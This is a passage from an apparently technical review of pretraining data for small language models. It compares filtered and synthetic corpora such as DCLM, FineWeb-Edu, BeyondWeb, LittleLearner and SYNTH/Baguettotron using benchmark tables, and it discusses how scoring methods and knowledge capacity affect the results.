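Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a rival collection, usually called DCLM, using a different idea of good text. They trained a simple classifier, based on words and pairs of words, to tell about 200,000 good examples from as many random web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team kept the 10% of pages that most resembled these examples, 3.8 trillion tokens in all. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the examples are mostly instructions, questions and answers on a wide range of topics, with little that resembles an encyclopaedia or a book.

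Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, compared the two collections before training their own model. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of each, and of mixtures of the two, keeping everything else the same. The scores are in per cent:

| Test | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| ARC | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
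| OpenBookQA | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| HellaSwag | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
| PIQA | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 |

Models trained on FineWeb-Edu score higher on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science. Those trained on DCLM do better on HellaSwag, as well as on CommonsenseQA and PIQA, which are about everyday life. The gaps are small, though, and some of the variation looks like noise. Training on a mixture with 40% FineWeb-Edu gave scores of 53.2% on ARC and 39.0% on OpenBookQA, lower than training on either collection alone, when one would expect scores in between.

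*DataComp-LM* reports the opposite result for MMLU. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens scored 50.8% with DCLM and 37.3% with FineWeb-Edu. After half as much training, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 26.3%, close to chance, although Ben Allal and colleagues' much smaller model, also trained on FineWeb-Edu, had reached 37.5%. The scoring method is the most likely reason. Li, Fang and colleagues appear to have used multiple-choice scoring, and small models at this stage of training can usually beat chance only when scored by completion. DCLM's filter selects text that resembles questions and answers, so training on DCLM may well have taught the model the letter format sooner.

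That probably isn't the whole explanation, because DCLM also led by 7 points in its average score across 22 tests, after correcting for guessing. Still, which collection looks better for MMLU seems to depend partly on how the test is scored.

### SmolLM2 beside Qwen2.5

SmolLM2 has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, which cost around $250,000 in computing. For its web text, Ben Allal and colleagues chose a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM because it nearly matched the better of the two collections on most tests. They included code from the start and added mathematics later, adjusting the mixture during training in response to benchmark scores. After 8 trillion tokens they changed the web text to 40% FineWeb-Edu and 60% DCLM because they found that more DCLM slightly improved MMLU scores when the model answered with letters. In the last trillion tokens,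 the mixture was 58% web text, 24% code, 14% mathematics and 4% synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories.

These are the scores, in per cent, at the end of each stage:

| Tokens so far | MMLU, multiple-choice scoring | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion | 29.6 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| 8 trillion | 38.0 | 60.1 | 65.3 |
| 10 trillion | 42.5 | 58.7 | 66.3 |
| 11 trillion | 48.9 | 61.0 | 69.3 |

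The MMLU score rose by 19 points, while ARC rose by one and HellaSwag by three. Under completion scoring, MMLU seemed to level off over the first 10 trillion tokens, so much of the 19-point rise probably came from the model learning to answer with letters, as it did for OLMo-7B. Ben Allal and colleagues similarly conclude that long training can give small models a skill usually associated with larger ones.

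They then compared the finished base model with two others of similar size. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B had trained on 18 trillion tokens. They had not monitored MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA or Natural Questions during training, so those three are the fairest tests of whether SmolLM2's gains extend beyond the benchmarks that guided its data. All scores are in per cent:

| Test | SmolLM2-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
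|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 68.7 | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| ARC | 60.5 | 58.5 | 49.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (not monitored) | 19.4 | 13.7 | 11.7 |
| TriviaQA (not monitored) | 36.7 | 20.9 | 28.1 |
| Natural Questions (not monitored) | 8.7 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| GSM8K | 31.1 | 61.7 | 7.6 |
| HumanEval | 22.6 | 37.2 | 18.9 |

SmolLM2 leads Qwen by about 2 points on HellaSwag and ARC but is far behind in mathematics and programming. On factual recall, it leads by 16 points on TriviaQA but is slightly behind on Natural Questions. One possible reason for the conflicting results is that the models differ in how readily they give a short answer in the expected form. The TriviaQA lead suggests that a filtered collection of this size still contains plenty of facts.

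SmolLM2's lead on MMLU-Pro is also doubtful. After instruction fine-tuning, it scored 19.3% and Qwen scored 24.2%. Qwen's base model had scored not far above the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten options. It seems unlikely that fine-tuning taught Qwen so much more about the subjects, so the base model probably knew more than its score showed.

The comparison leaves out MMLU itself. Gu and colleagues measured 56.5% on MMLU for the older Qwen2-1.5B under OLMES, well above SmolLM2's 48.9%, although the prompts differed. Because all three models in the comparison are small, the results show that SmolLM2 is competitive for its size, but not that it matches a much larger model.

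### Whether "quality" just means higher benchmark scores

One objection is that these filters define quality by the tests they are supposed to improve. Penedo and colleagues chose a cut-off grade of 3 because it best balanced performance on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks against performance on others such as HellaSwag. Their prompt gives higher grades to text suited to teaching schoolchildren, which is probably why scores improved most on ARC, which has school science questions.

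DCLM's filter came from a similar search. Li, Fang and colleagues tried several sets of examples of good text and kept the one that produced the best scores. Using Wikipedia for the examples gave an average of 35.7 on their 22 tests, compared with 41.0 for the instructions and Reddit posts. In another experiment, adding Wikipedia, books, research papers and similar sources to DCLM lowered the average by about a point. They also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for choosing training text.

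*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the assumption behind most such filters, that a model will do better if its training text resembles a small, trusted sample. A classifier may learn that sample's style as well as its content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted pages to look like Wikipedia articles and found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier reversed its decision on about 7% of them, accepting pages it would otherwise have excluded.

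Developers can reasonably reply that all text is good for some purpose, and that explaining school science well is a useful purpose for a small model. Copied test questions don't seem to explain DCLM's gains. When Li, Fang and colleagues removed the passages that overlapped with MMLU and HellaSwag and trained again, the MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7% and the HellaSwag score from 77.9% to 78.4%.

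DCLM's filter may still favor text that gives models practice at the test format. Giving every model the same practice would show how much of a filter's advantage remains. More tests like TriviaQA would also show this, provided the models differ only in their training text. SmolLM2 and Qwen differ in other ways too.

### A smaller model on rewritten web text

BeyondWeb is a more direct test of whether better text can make up for a model's smaller size. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, used language models to rewrite well-rated pages from DCLM, for example as questions and answers or in a teacher's tone. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained partly on this text beat most 8-billion-parameter models trained on other collections.

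All these models trained on 180 billion tokens. One kind used only RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. For the others, 60% of the tokens came from RedPajama and 40% were synthetic. Cosmopedia consists of newly written textbooks, blog posts and stories, while WRAP and Nemotron-Synth, like BeyondWeb, are rewritten web pages. The last column averages 14 tests, and all scores are in per cent:

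| Parameters | Training text | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | RedPajama | 33.0 | 58.6 | 33.8 | 53.5 |
| 3 billion | BeyondWeb | 46.7 | 63.5 | 37.7 | 60.8 |
| 8 billion | RedPajama | 35.0 | 65.7 | 36.0 | 56.6 |
| 8 billion | WRAP | 39.9 | 64.3 | 37.8 | 58.4 |
| 8 billion | Cosmopedia | 41.5 | 68.2 | 37.8 | 58.6 |
| 8 billion | Nemotron-Synth | 46.1 | 69.1 | 40.0 | 61.1 |
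| 8 billion | BeyondWeb | 51.8 | 69.1 | 40.6 | 63.7 |

On average, the 3-billion-parameter BeyondWeb model beats the 8-billion-parameter RedPajama model by 4.2 points and comes within 0.3 points of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on Nemotron-Synth. On ARC-Challenge, it leads the larger RedPajama model by nearly 12 points. On HellaSwag, it trails every larger model, though the WRAP model's lead of 0.8 points is within the margin of error. Better text raised the HellaSwag score by 5 points at 3 billion parameters, while moving from 3 to 8 billion parameters on RedPajama raised it by 7. When both sizes were trained on BeyondWeb, the larger model scored 3 to 6 points higher on all three tests.

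The large models are also weak baselines, since Llama 3 8B trained on more than 80 times as many tokens. DatologyAI used completion scoring, which tends to understate the lead of stronger models on ARC and MMLU. None of its 14 tests measures closed-book recall, and the company has an interest in showing that curation works. Even so, the comparison between the two 3-billion-parameter models is well controlled, and a 14-point gain on ARC-Challenge is too large to dismiss.

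In a smaller experiment, DatologyAI also found that simple summaries of web pages worked about as well as Cosmopedia's textbooks, which suggests that some of the gains come from packing more information into each token. Using a rewriting model with more than 3 billion parameters brought little further improvement. If the gains came mainly from the rewriting model's own knowledge, its size would probably matter more.

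### How LittleLearner's text was filtered by school grade

FineWeb-Edu's filter selects pages that are educational. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) went further and removed everything above Grade 5, the last year of American elementary school, when pupils are about 10 or 11. They wanted to be confident about what the model had not been taught. If a model trained on the whole web learns algebra from a few examples, it may only be recalling algebra from its training data. This is much less likely with LittleLearner.

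The filter has five stages:

1. The first uses published estimates of the age at which people learn each word. Where a word had no estimate, Li, Zeller and colleagues predicted one from how common the word is. They discarded a page if more than 5% of its words are normally learned after age 12.
2. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then sorted a sample of pages into elementary school, middle school, high school and beyond. Several prompts voted on each page, with ties going to the higher grade. Labelling all of FineWeb-Edu like this would have cost about $46 million, so the labels served to train two cheaper classifiers, a fast one and a slower, more accurate one.
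3. Those classifiers sorted the rest of the collection.
4. A set of rules removed pages with notation such as exponents, square roots and algebraic equations. This affected only about 0.1% of the pages that were left.
5. The last stage removed pages with words that are much more typical of higher grades.

For the last stage, they scored each word *w* by

score(*w*) = log₂(rate above Grade 5 / rate up to Grade 5)

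where a rate is the word's share of all tokens in the pages at that level. If "molecule" made up 8 tokens per million in the harder pages and 1 per million in the elementary ones, its score would be log₂ 8, or 3. Words with high scores went on a list, and pages containing them were the first to go when the team cut the collection to size.

Li, Zeller and colleagues tested the filter on 460 passages with known grade levels from textbooks and recommended reading. It rejected every passage above Grade 5 but kept only about 35% of the elementary ones, a loss they accepted to keep the boundary sharp. The elementary passages it rejected were longer, with a median of 205 words against 115 for those it kept, so the remaining text is simpler than what pupils read.

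The researchers had also used these passages while designing the filter, so a second collection, WeeBit, is a more independent check. The filter kept 2.5% of WeeBit's 6,000 harder passages. The researchers read those and found only three with ideas that were clearly too advanced. Most of the rest were simple stories or badly extracted web pages. They also searched the final text for 126 technical phrases from the curriculum for Grade 6 and above, such as "kinetic energy", and found at least one in 0.09% of passages.

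The result was 88 billion tokens, on which Li, Zeller and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters from scratch. A small part of the text in the final phase of training was mathematics and instructions that Gemini had rewritten to elementary level. For each size, they also trained a control with the same design, number of tokens and training method. They call the controls "unfiltered", but the controls' training text came from FineWeb-Edu and had already passed the educational filter. The experiment therefore measures the effect of removing higher-grade text and does not compare educational text with ordinary web text.

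### Elementary mathematics and Grade 8

The main test was MathCAMPS, a set of machine-written math problems, each tied to a standard in the American school curriculum. On problems up to Grade 5, the smallest LittleLearner beat its control, but the larger LittleLearners scored about the same as theirs. On Grade 6 and 7 problems, many of which need only elementary arithmetic, larger LittleLearners did somewhat better than smaller ones. On Grade 8 problems, all three LittleLearners scored about as low as the test allows.

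Li, Zeller and colleagues think the smallest model outperformed its control because it had no high-school algebra or calculus competing for its limited capacity. It had also seen more elementary text, since both models trained on the same number of tokens and the control's included harder subjects. These explanations are hard to separate, but either could account for the advantage fading with size, because a larger model can learn the elementary material from a smaller share of its text and still have room for the rest. Ben Allal and colleagues found something similar when they trained versions of SmolLM2 with 135 and 360 million parameters. These did best when DCLM was also filtered with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, a stricter selection than the one used for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

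This is some of the best evidence that narrow data can help a small model, because the control is so closely matched. But it covers only elementary mathematics, and the comparison is with a model of the same size.

LittleLearner also lacks facts outside mathematics. On science questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the 5-billion-parameter model could answer those within the elementary curriculum, but its accuracy fell sharply on harder ones. The control did about equally well on both. LittleLearner also doesn't indicate when a question is beyond its knowledge. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics, it replied that this is "a cat with two faces".

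To test whether LittleLearner can do Grade 8 mathematics but rarely shows it, the researchers let the 5-billion-parameter models try each problem 1,024 times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The gains had almost stopped after about 100 attempts, and LittleLearner still solved far fewer Grade 8 problems than its control. The paper gives the number as fewer than half as many in one place and about two-thirds as many in another. Either figure is well above the floor, so LittleLearner does sometimes reach a right answer, but a single success in a thousand attempts may be little more than luck.

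How numbers are split into tokens doesn't explain the gap between LittleLearner and the control. In the versions with 2 billion parameters, splitting numbers into single digits raised accuracy on questions above Grade 5 from 1.1% to 1.8% for LittleLearner and from 4.6% to 10.3% for the control.

### Harder training problems and worked examples

Li, Zeller and colleagues then tried to teach the 5-billion-parameter model what its pre-training had left out. They first fine-tuned it on elementary word problems and reading exercises, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to mathematics problems. They gave one copy only elementary problems and another copy problems from all grades.

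Both copies improved at elementary mathematics, and the second showed no visible advantage from the harder problems. Above Grade 5, LittleLearner improved a little and the control improved considerably more, so the gap between them widened. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pre-training.

However, the design of the reinforcement learning makes this a limited test. The researchers regularly reselected the practice problems, keeping those the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. This would have removed problems it never solved, so the copy meant to practise on all grades may have seen little of the hardest material. The researchers also did not fine-tune LittleLearner on worked solutions to Grade 8 problems, which would be the more obvious way to teach it something new.

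Worked examples in the prompt didn't help with harder problems either. The researchers wrote solutions in the style of a pupil explaining each step and showed the model three at a time. They also tried solutions containing only equations, and answers with no working. These are the fine-tuned 5-billion-parameter model's scores in per cent:

| Examples in the prompt | Up to Grade 5 | Above Grade 5 |
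|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 6.0 |
| Three solutions in ordinary sentences | 36.8 | 5.9 |
| Three solutions as equations only | 17.0 | 1.6 |
| Three answers without working | 9.2 | 0.2 |

The model copied the form of the examples closely. When the examples gave only answers, it cut its replies from about 350 characters to 41 and lost most of its accuracy, presumably because it no longer worked through the steps. Only the solutions written in ordinary sentences helped, and only with elementary problems. The paper describes writing these solutions for 43 elementary standards, so the harder problems may not have come with equally hard examples. Written explanations of the method, which did cover higher grades, had no effect. Li, Zeller and colleagues acknowledge that a model with 5 billion parameters, trained on 88 billion tokens, may be poor at learning from its prompt.

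The LittleLearner paper reports no scores on HellaSwag, ARC or MMLU. It mentions ARC and MMLU only in a list of materials, as data for later training, and training on them would make future scores harder to interpret. ARC would otherwise be an interesting test, because some of its questions fall within LittleLearner's curriculum and others well outside it. If the mathematics results carry over to science, a LittleLearner of any size would have to guess the answers to most of the eighth-grade questions, which make up a large part of the test.

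## A model trained only on text generated from Wikipedia: Baguettotron

The company Pleias chose about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, had language models turn them into questions, reasoning and answers, and trained its Baguettotron models on the result. *It's All Training*, a September 2026 paper by Pleias and several universities, compares the 600-million-parameter version with Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. Baguettotron's average score on 22 multiple-choice tests comes within 5 points of Qwen's, and it was trained on less than half a per cent as many tokens.

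These two models are the same size, so the comparison is about how much text a small model needs. The paper's tests of factual knowledge also include larger general models.

### How articles became exercises

Pleias started from Wikipedia's "vital articles", about 50,000 topics that volunteer editors consider most important for an encyclopaedia. It added 8,698 articles, mainly on law, medicine and chemistry, to fill gaps found in early evaluations, and several thousand Wikibooks pages, mostly about cooking. It used the 10,000 most important articles section by section, but only the opening summaries of the other 40,000 vital articles. These source passages, called seeds in the paper, total about 80 million tokens, less than 1% of English Wikipedia.

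Google's Gemma 3 12B then wrote a hundred questions about each passage. The team fine-tuned it on about 7,000 examples from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, because prompting a large model without fine-tuning had produced questions that were too similar. For each question, a program randomly picked the type, difficulty, language and kind of person asking.

Another fine-tuned model received the question, its passage and a related passage, and wrote reasoning followed by an answer. *SYNTH* (2025), the post announcing the collection, calls this "backreasoning". The model can see the answer in the passage but writes as if it had to work it out.

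Suppose a passage says that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 and joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. One question might be why steamships from London to Bombay no longer had to go around Africa after that year. Another might be what Napoleon said at the opening, and a good answer would point out that he had died decades earlier. A fifth of the questions, like this one, call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because a model trained without them would learn to answer every question confidently.

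Pleias used similar procedures to produce arithmetic problems, editing tasks, creative writing, multiple-choice questions, and answers based on supplied documents. The finished collection, also called SYNTH, has about 78 million examples averaging a thousand tokens each, or almost 80 billion tokens. About a fifth is in languages other than English, and Pleias left out code.

SYNTH's examples already consist of requests and responses, so a model that learns to predict them also learns to respond. Pleias therefore trained Baguettotron without separate instruction fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. All of Baguettotron's pre-training resembled instruction fine-tuning, whereas its forerunner, Phi-1.5, learned mostly from textbook-style prose.

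Baguettotron still depends on web text indirectly, because Gemma and Gemini learned to write and reason from far larger collections of text. The token counts also leave out the compute used to generate the training data. Producing SYNTH took about 6,100 processor-hours, excluding Gemini's computation, which is seven times as many as training the 600-million-parameter model on it. Other developers can reuse the published text, which spreads this compute over more models.

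### Baguettotron beside other small models

The 600-million-parameter model trained on 158 billion tokens, about two passes over SYNTH, while Qwen3-0.6B trained on about 36 trillion. The 22 multiple-choice tests were MMLU, both ARC sets and specialised tests in fields such as medicine, finance and geography, so HellaSwag was probably not among them. Each model was given the options and wrote a reply, from which a program extracted the chosen letter.

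Baguettotron averaged 42.2%, 4.7 points below Qwen. Its raw score was 90% of Qwen's, but only 79% once both are corrected for guessing among four options. On eight tests with open-ended answers, Baguettotron trailed by 0.7 points.

Its MMLU score must be between about 40 and 44%, because *It's All Training* gives the same average, 42.2%, with and without MMLU. The paper reports that the Baguettotron models lag substantially on ARC-Challenge and attributes this to the limited range of source articles. Phi-1.5 had done best on that test, perhaps because its textbooks covered school science and daily life, whereas an encyclopaedia article on evaporation may not include everyday examples such as a drying puddle.

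Pleias also trained Monad, which has only 56 million parameters. Its multiple-choice average was higher than that of SmolLM2-360M, a model six times its size, but this could easily reflect better handling of answer letters.

### Two controls that stayed at chance

To isolate the effect of the data, the team trained two more models with the same design, tokenizer and number of training steps as the 600-million-parameter Baguettotron. One used FineWiki, the text of English Wikipedia, and the other used FinePDFs-Edu, a collection of educational PDF documents. Neither control could produce valid multiple-choice answers after pre-training. The team therefore fine-tuned both on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 practice questions from MMLU's auxiliary training set, which doesn't overlap with the test. The scores are in per cent:

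| Pre-training text | Passes over the text | Separate fine-tuning | 22 multiple-choice tests | MMLU | 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWiki | about 17 | yes | 26.1 | 24.0 | 10.2 |
| FinePDFs-Edu | about 1.2 | yes | 25.1 | 25.6 | 13.5 |
| SYNTH | about 2 | no | 42.2 | 40 to 44 | 24.3 |

The controls trail by 16 to 17 points on multiple choice. *It's All Training* argues that answer format can't fully explain this gap, because the controls had been fine-tuned for the format. But both controls still scored at chance, so the fine-tuning may not have taught them the format.

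Earlier results suggest that the controls had too little training to do better. Each used about 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations in pre-training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older general models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, even after 64,000 practice questions. Training on SYNTH evidently gets a model above chance with less computing, which is an advantage for anyone who wants a small model that answers questions. It remains unclear how much of the 16-point gap is due to knowledge.

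Baguettotron had also been trained on far more question answering than the controls. Fine-tuning made up about 0.2% of the controls' training, while SYNTH consists entirely of questions and answers, some of them multiple-choice. According to *SYNTH*, the 321-million-parameter Baguettotron got consistent results on MMLU after 9,000 training steps, or about 9 billion tokens, while OLMo-7B needed about 400 billion. The post attributes the early rise to the reasoning in the training text, but training on the question-and-answer format seems a simpler explanation.

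A further experiment supports this. The team retrained the 600-million-parameter model on SYNTH with the reasoning removed but the questions and answers unchanged. Its multiple-choice average fell only from 42.2% to 41.8%. Its open-ended average fell from 24.3% to 22.0%, mainly because it scored 9 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 10 points lower on NuclearQA, which covers nuclear science. Factual recall on TriviaQA hardly changed (24.0% with reasoning, 25.3% without). Each version was trained only once, so small differences mean little.

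Repetition may also have handicapped the FineWiki control, which made 17 passes over its text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) cites earlier work showing that gains shrink after about four passes. In the paper's own experiments, repeating documents in rephrased and reformatted versions was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as repeating them unchanged. That may account for some of SYNTH's advantage over plain Wikipedia, but repetition can't explain why the FinePDFs-Edu control also scored at chance, since that model saw most of its text only once.

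The FineWiki model's training data also covered more than a hundred times as much source text as Baguettotron's, which included about 200 questions for each source passage. A control trained on the original passages alone would show how much of the gain comes from the choice of articles and how much from rewriting them.

The open-ended results are better evidence for SYNTH, because those tests don't require answer letters. A language model graded the replies as correct or incorrect, so an unusual format should have mattered less. On these tests, the controls trail SYNTH by 11 to 14 points, and removing the reasoning from SYNTH would narrow the gap by only about 2 points.

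### The same text under completion scoring

An independent experiment gives a much less favourable result. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained identical 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens from each of eight collections. They used completion-style prompts with three solved examples. Their scores aren't percentages of right answers, and many are below what guessing would give, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

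| Test | DCLM | FineWeb, high educational grades | FineWeb, low educational grades | SYNTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 15.26 | 17.31 | 3.87 | 10.87 |
| MMLU, corrected version | 12.78 | 12.15 | 6.97 | 11.23 |
| HellaSwag | 9.25 | 7.51 | 8.95 | 4.71 |
| TriviaQA | 13.76 | 11.62 | 10.83 | 6.07 |

The model trained on SYNTH scores below those trained on the two good web collections on all four tests. It beats the model trained on poorly graded web pages on ARC-Easy and MMLU, but its HellaSwag score is the lowest for any of the eight collections. Training Phi-1.5 on textbooks did not hurt its HellaSwag score in this way, perhaps because the textbooks were continuous prose, which is closer to HellaSwag's passages than SYNTH's questions and answers are.

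This set-up probably puts SYNTH at a disadvantage, much as scoring by answer letter put the web-trained controls at one. SYNTH trains models to take a question and reason before answering, and completion scoring gives them no chance to do that. Pleias' *Baguettotron*, the description published with the 321-million-parameter model, says that switching off the reasoning significantly lowers performance on most tasks, especially recall of encyclopaedic facts. The 21 billion tokens were also only about a quarter of SYNTH. Still, because the ranking reverses with the scoring method, it can't show that models learn more from one text than the other.

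### Facts about the articles it was trained on

Pleias's strongest claim concerns factual accuracy. The team picked 500 topics from the source articles and asked each model what it knew about them. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, split the replies into single claims and checked each against Wikipedia. If *S* claims are supported, *C* are contradicted and *I* are inconclusive, the two scores are

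share supported = *S* / (*S* + *C* + *I*)

precision = *S* / (*S* + *C*)

Suppose a model makes ten claims about a river, of which Wikipedia supports four, contradicts one and doesn't settle five. The share supported is 40% and the precision is 80%. These are the results for six models, in per cent, with the share supported averaged over topics:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Share supported | Precision |
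|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron-600M | 0.6 billion | 158 billion | 41.7 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 31.6 | 65.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 5 trillion | 29.5 | 77.4 |
| Baguettotron-MoE | 13 billion (1 billion active) | 50 billion | 46.3 | 81.7 |
| OLMoE | 7 billion (1 billion active) | 5.1 trillion | 33.4 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 16 billion (2.8 billion active) | 2 trillion | 38.3 | 82.9 |

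The last three are mixture-of-experts models, which, like Logos, use only some of their parameters for each token.

The 600-million-parameter Baguettotron leads Phi-4-mini, a model six times its size, by 12 points in the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. But Wikipedia also contradicted 11% of Baguettotron's claims, compared with 8% of Phi-4-mini's. Baguettotron leads because more of Phi-4-mini's claims were inconclusive (65%, compared with 47%). The two models' precision is too close to tell which is better. *It's All Training* describes its models as best on both measures in every size group, but the other two mixture-of-experts models have slightly higher precision than Baguettotron-MoE.

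The test's treatment of inconclusive claims also favours Baguettotron. The checker compared replies with the passages used to make SYNTH, which for most topics means an article's opening summary. If Phi-4-mini correctly names a bridge over the river and the summary leaves it out, the claim counts as inconclusive. Baguettotron was trained on questions about that summary, so its replies will stay closer to it.

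### Facts about other articles

The team then repeated the test on 600 Wikipedia articles outside the source collection. They chose well-developed articles and matched them to the original topics by daily page views and by the share that were about people, so the new topics weren't simply more obscure. The results for two models with about a billion active parameters are in per cent:

| Model | Topics | Declined to answer | Precision when it answered |
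|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron-MoE | source articles | 19.8 | 81.8 |
| Baguettotron-MoE | other articles | 66.8 | 61.7 |
| OLMoE | source articles | 0.8 | 82.7 |
| OLMoE | other articles | 7.2 | 81.1 |

OLMoE, which was trained on web text, was almost as precise on the new topics as on the old ones. Baguettotron-MoE declined to answer two-thirds of the new questions, and its precision on the rest fell by 20 points. On the 302 topics whose titles never appear in SYNTH, it declined 74% of the questions and its precision was 55%.

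Declining to answer is often the right response, and training on unanswerable questions probably helped Baguettotron-MoE do this. When the models attempted an answer, OLMoE made 10,581 supported claims and 2,459 contradicted ones, while Baguettotron-MoE made 960 supported claims and 596 contradicted ones. A user who mainly wants to avoid false statements might prefer Baguettotron-MoE, but OLMoE would give someone looking for information eleven times as many supported claims.

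Which model wins therefore depends on the topics tested. On the source articles, 46% of all Baguettotron-MoE's claims were supported, compared with 33% of OLMoE's. On the other articles, counting only attempted answers, the figures were 27% and 43%. A test drawn equally from both groups would be nearly tied, at about 37% and 38%. These figures are rough because the checker used full articles for the other topics, and a full article can confirm more claims than a summary can.

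A model can store only a limited number of bits per parameter, so it makes sense to concentrate a small model's training on chosen topics. This makes the model a specialist, however, and a test confined to those topics measures how well it learned its training material. TriviaQA and SimpleQA are more neutral tests because their questions weren't drawn from SYNTH's articles. The 600-million-parameter Baguettotron scores 24.0% on TriviaQA and 1.9% on SimpleQA.

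The model's written reasoning gives some warning of errors. SYNTH uses symbols to mark claims as certain or uncertain, and Baguettotron learned to use them. When symbols for certainty dominated Baguettotron-MoE's reasoning, 50% of its claims were supported, compared with 41% when symbols for uncertainty dominated. The difference was 4 points for the 600-million-parameter model, and there was none for Monad.

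### Fine-tuning for telecommunications

Pleias also used its method to fine-tune the finished 600-million-parameter model on telecommunications. The team generated about 460 million tokens of questions and answers from about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia articles on the subject and 90 million tokens of technical standards for mobile networks. The model's accuracy on TeleQnA, a test of telecommunications knowledge, rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. Its factual score on questions about the standards rose from 21.5% to 38.8%.

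The small amount of Wikipedia material seems to have produced most of the improvement in the model's written answers. Claude Opus 4.5 graded replies to 50 telecommunications questions from 0 to 100. The original model scored 27.8, a version fine-tuned only on the Wikipedia material scored 58.7, and a version that also used the standards scored 67.8. Much of the gain came from expanding abbreviations correctly, whereas the original model had tended to invent plausible meanings.

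The generated exercises included multiple-choice questions, so some of the 15-point gain on TeleQnA may come from practice with that format. The team didn't compare the result with a larger general model or report how the fine-tuning affected MMLU and ARC. The result shows that the method can teach a small model a subject, but not that the model would beat a larger one on that subject or keep its general scores.

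### Limits of the recipe

*It's All Training* acknowledges that the source articles strictly limit what the models can know. These articles also reflect the interests of English-speaking Wikipedia contributors, which the paper says match standard benchmarks well. That match helps the models' scores, but the scores don't show how the models would do on subjects that neither Wikipedia's editors nor test designers consider important. The exercises are designed for small models, so a larger one would need harder material, as well as code and tasks with many steps.

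Pleias left out web text to isolate the effect of SYNTH, and lists mixtures of the two as future work. Niklaus and colleagues have tried such mixtures with other synthetic text. They had a model rewrite web pages as mathematics problems, question-and-answer lists, tables or tutorials, then trained models on each kind of text alone or mixed equally with ordinary web pages. The mixture had the higher average score in all four cases, though the difference was tiny for mathematics problems. Most of the improvement was on HellaSwag and two other common-sense tests, where models trained only on synthetic text did worst.

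## How many facts a small model can hold

Baguettotron-MoE could recall a good deal about the articles behind its training text and much less about others. A model can lack a fact because it has too few parameters to store it, or because its training text mentioned the fact too rarely or not at all. Better text can fix only the second problem, so whether careful data can make up for size depends on how much a small model can store and how close real models come to that limit.

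### Counting knowledge in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models can store by using facts about invented people, because nobody knows how many facts an ordinary web page contains or how often each one appears in a model's training data. A program gave each person a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, then wrote a short biography like this one: *Marta Ellen Voss was born on 3 May 1961. She spent her childhood in Tulsa. She took a degree in chemistry.* The researchers trained models from scratch on only these biographies.

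Because the values are random, a model can't work any of them out and has to store each one. Picking one city out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. If a value has *D* possibilities and the model gives the right one a probability of *p*, the number of bits it has stored is

bits = log₂(*D* × *p*)

A model that gives the right city a probability of 1 has stored all 7.6 bits. One that gives it a probability of one half has stored 6.6 bits, and one that gives all 200 cities equal probability has stored none. A birth date takes 16 bits and a whole biography takes 47.6. The model also needs a few bits per person to store which names exist.

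Allen-Zhu and Li trained models similar to GPT-2, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. Each fact appeared 1,000 times, mostly in different wordings. The models could store about 2 bits per parameter whatever their size, and none stored more than 2.3. When the biographies held no more than 1.8 bits of information per parameter, the models learned them almost perfectly. By that rule, a model with 100 million parameters could learn the biographies of about 3.4 million people before it began to lose details.

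The network's design made little difference. A mixture-of-experts model used less than 9% of its parameters for any one token, yet stored only 1.3 times less per parameter. For storing facts, Logos would therefore count as a model with nearly 8 billion parameters, not 1.2 billion.

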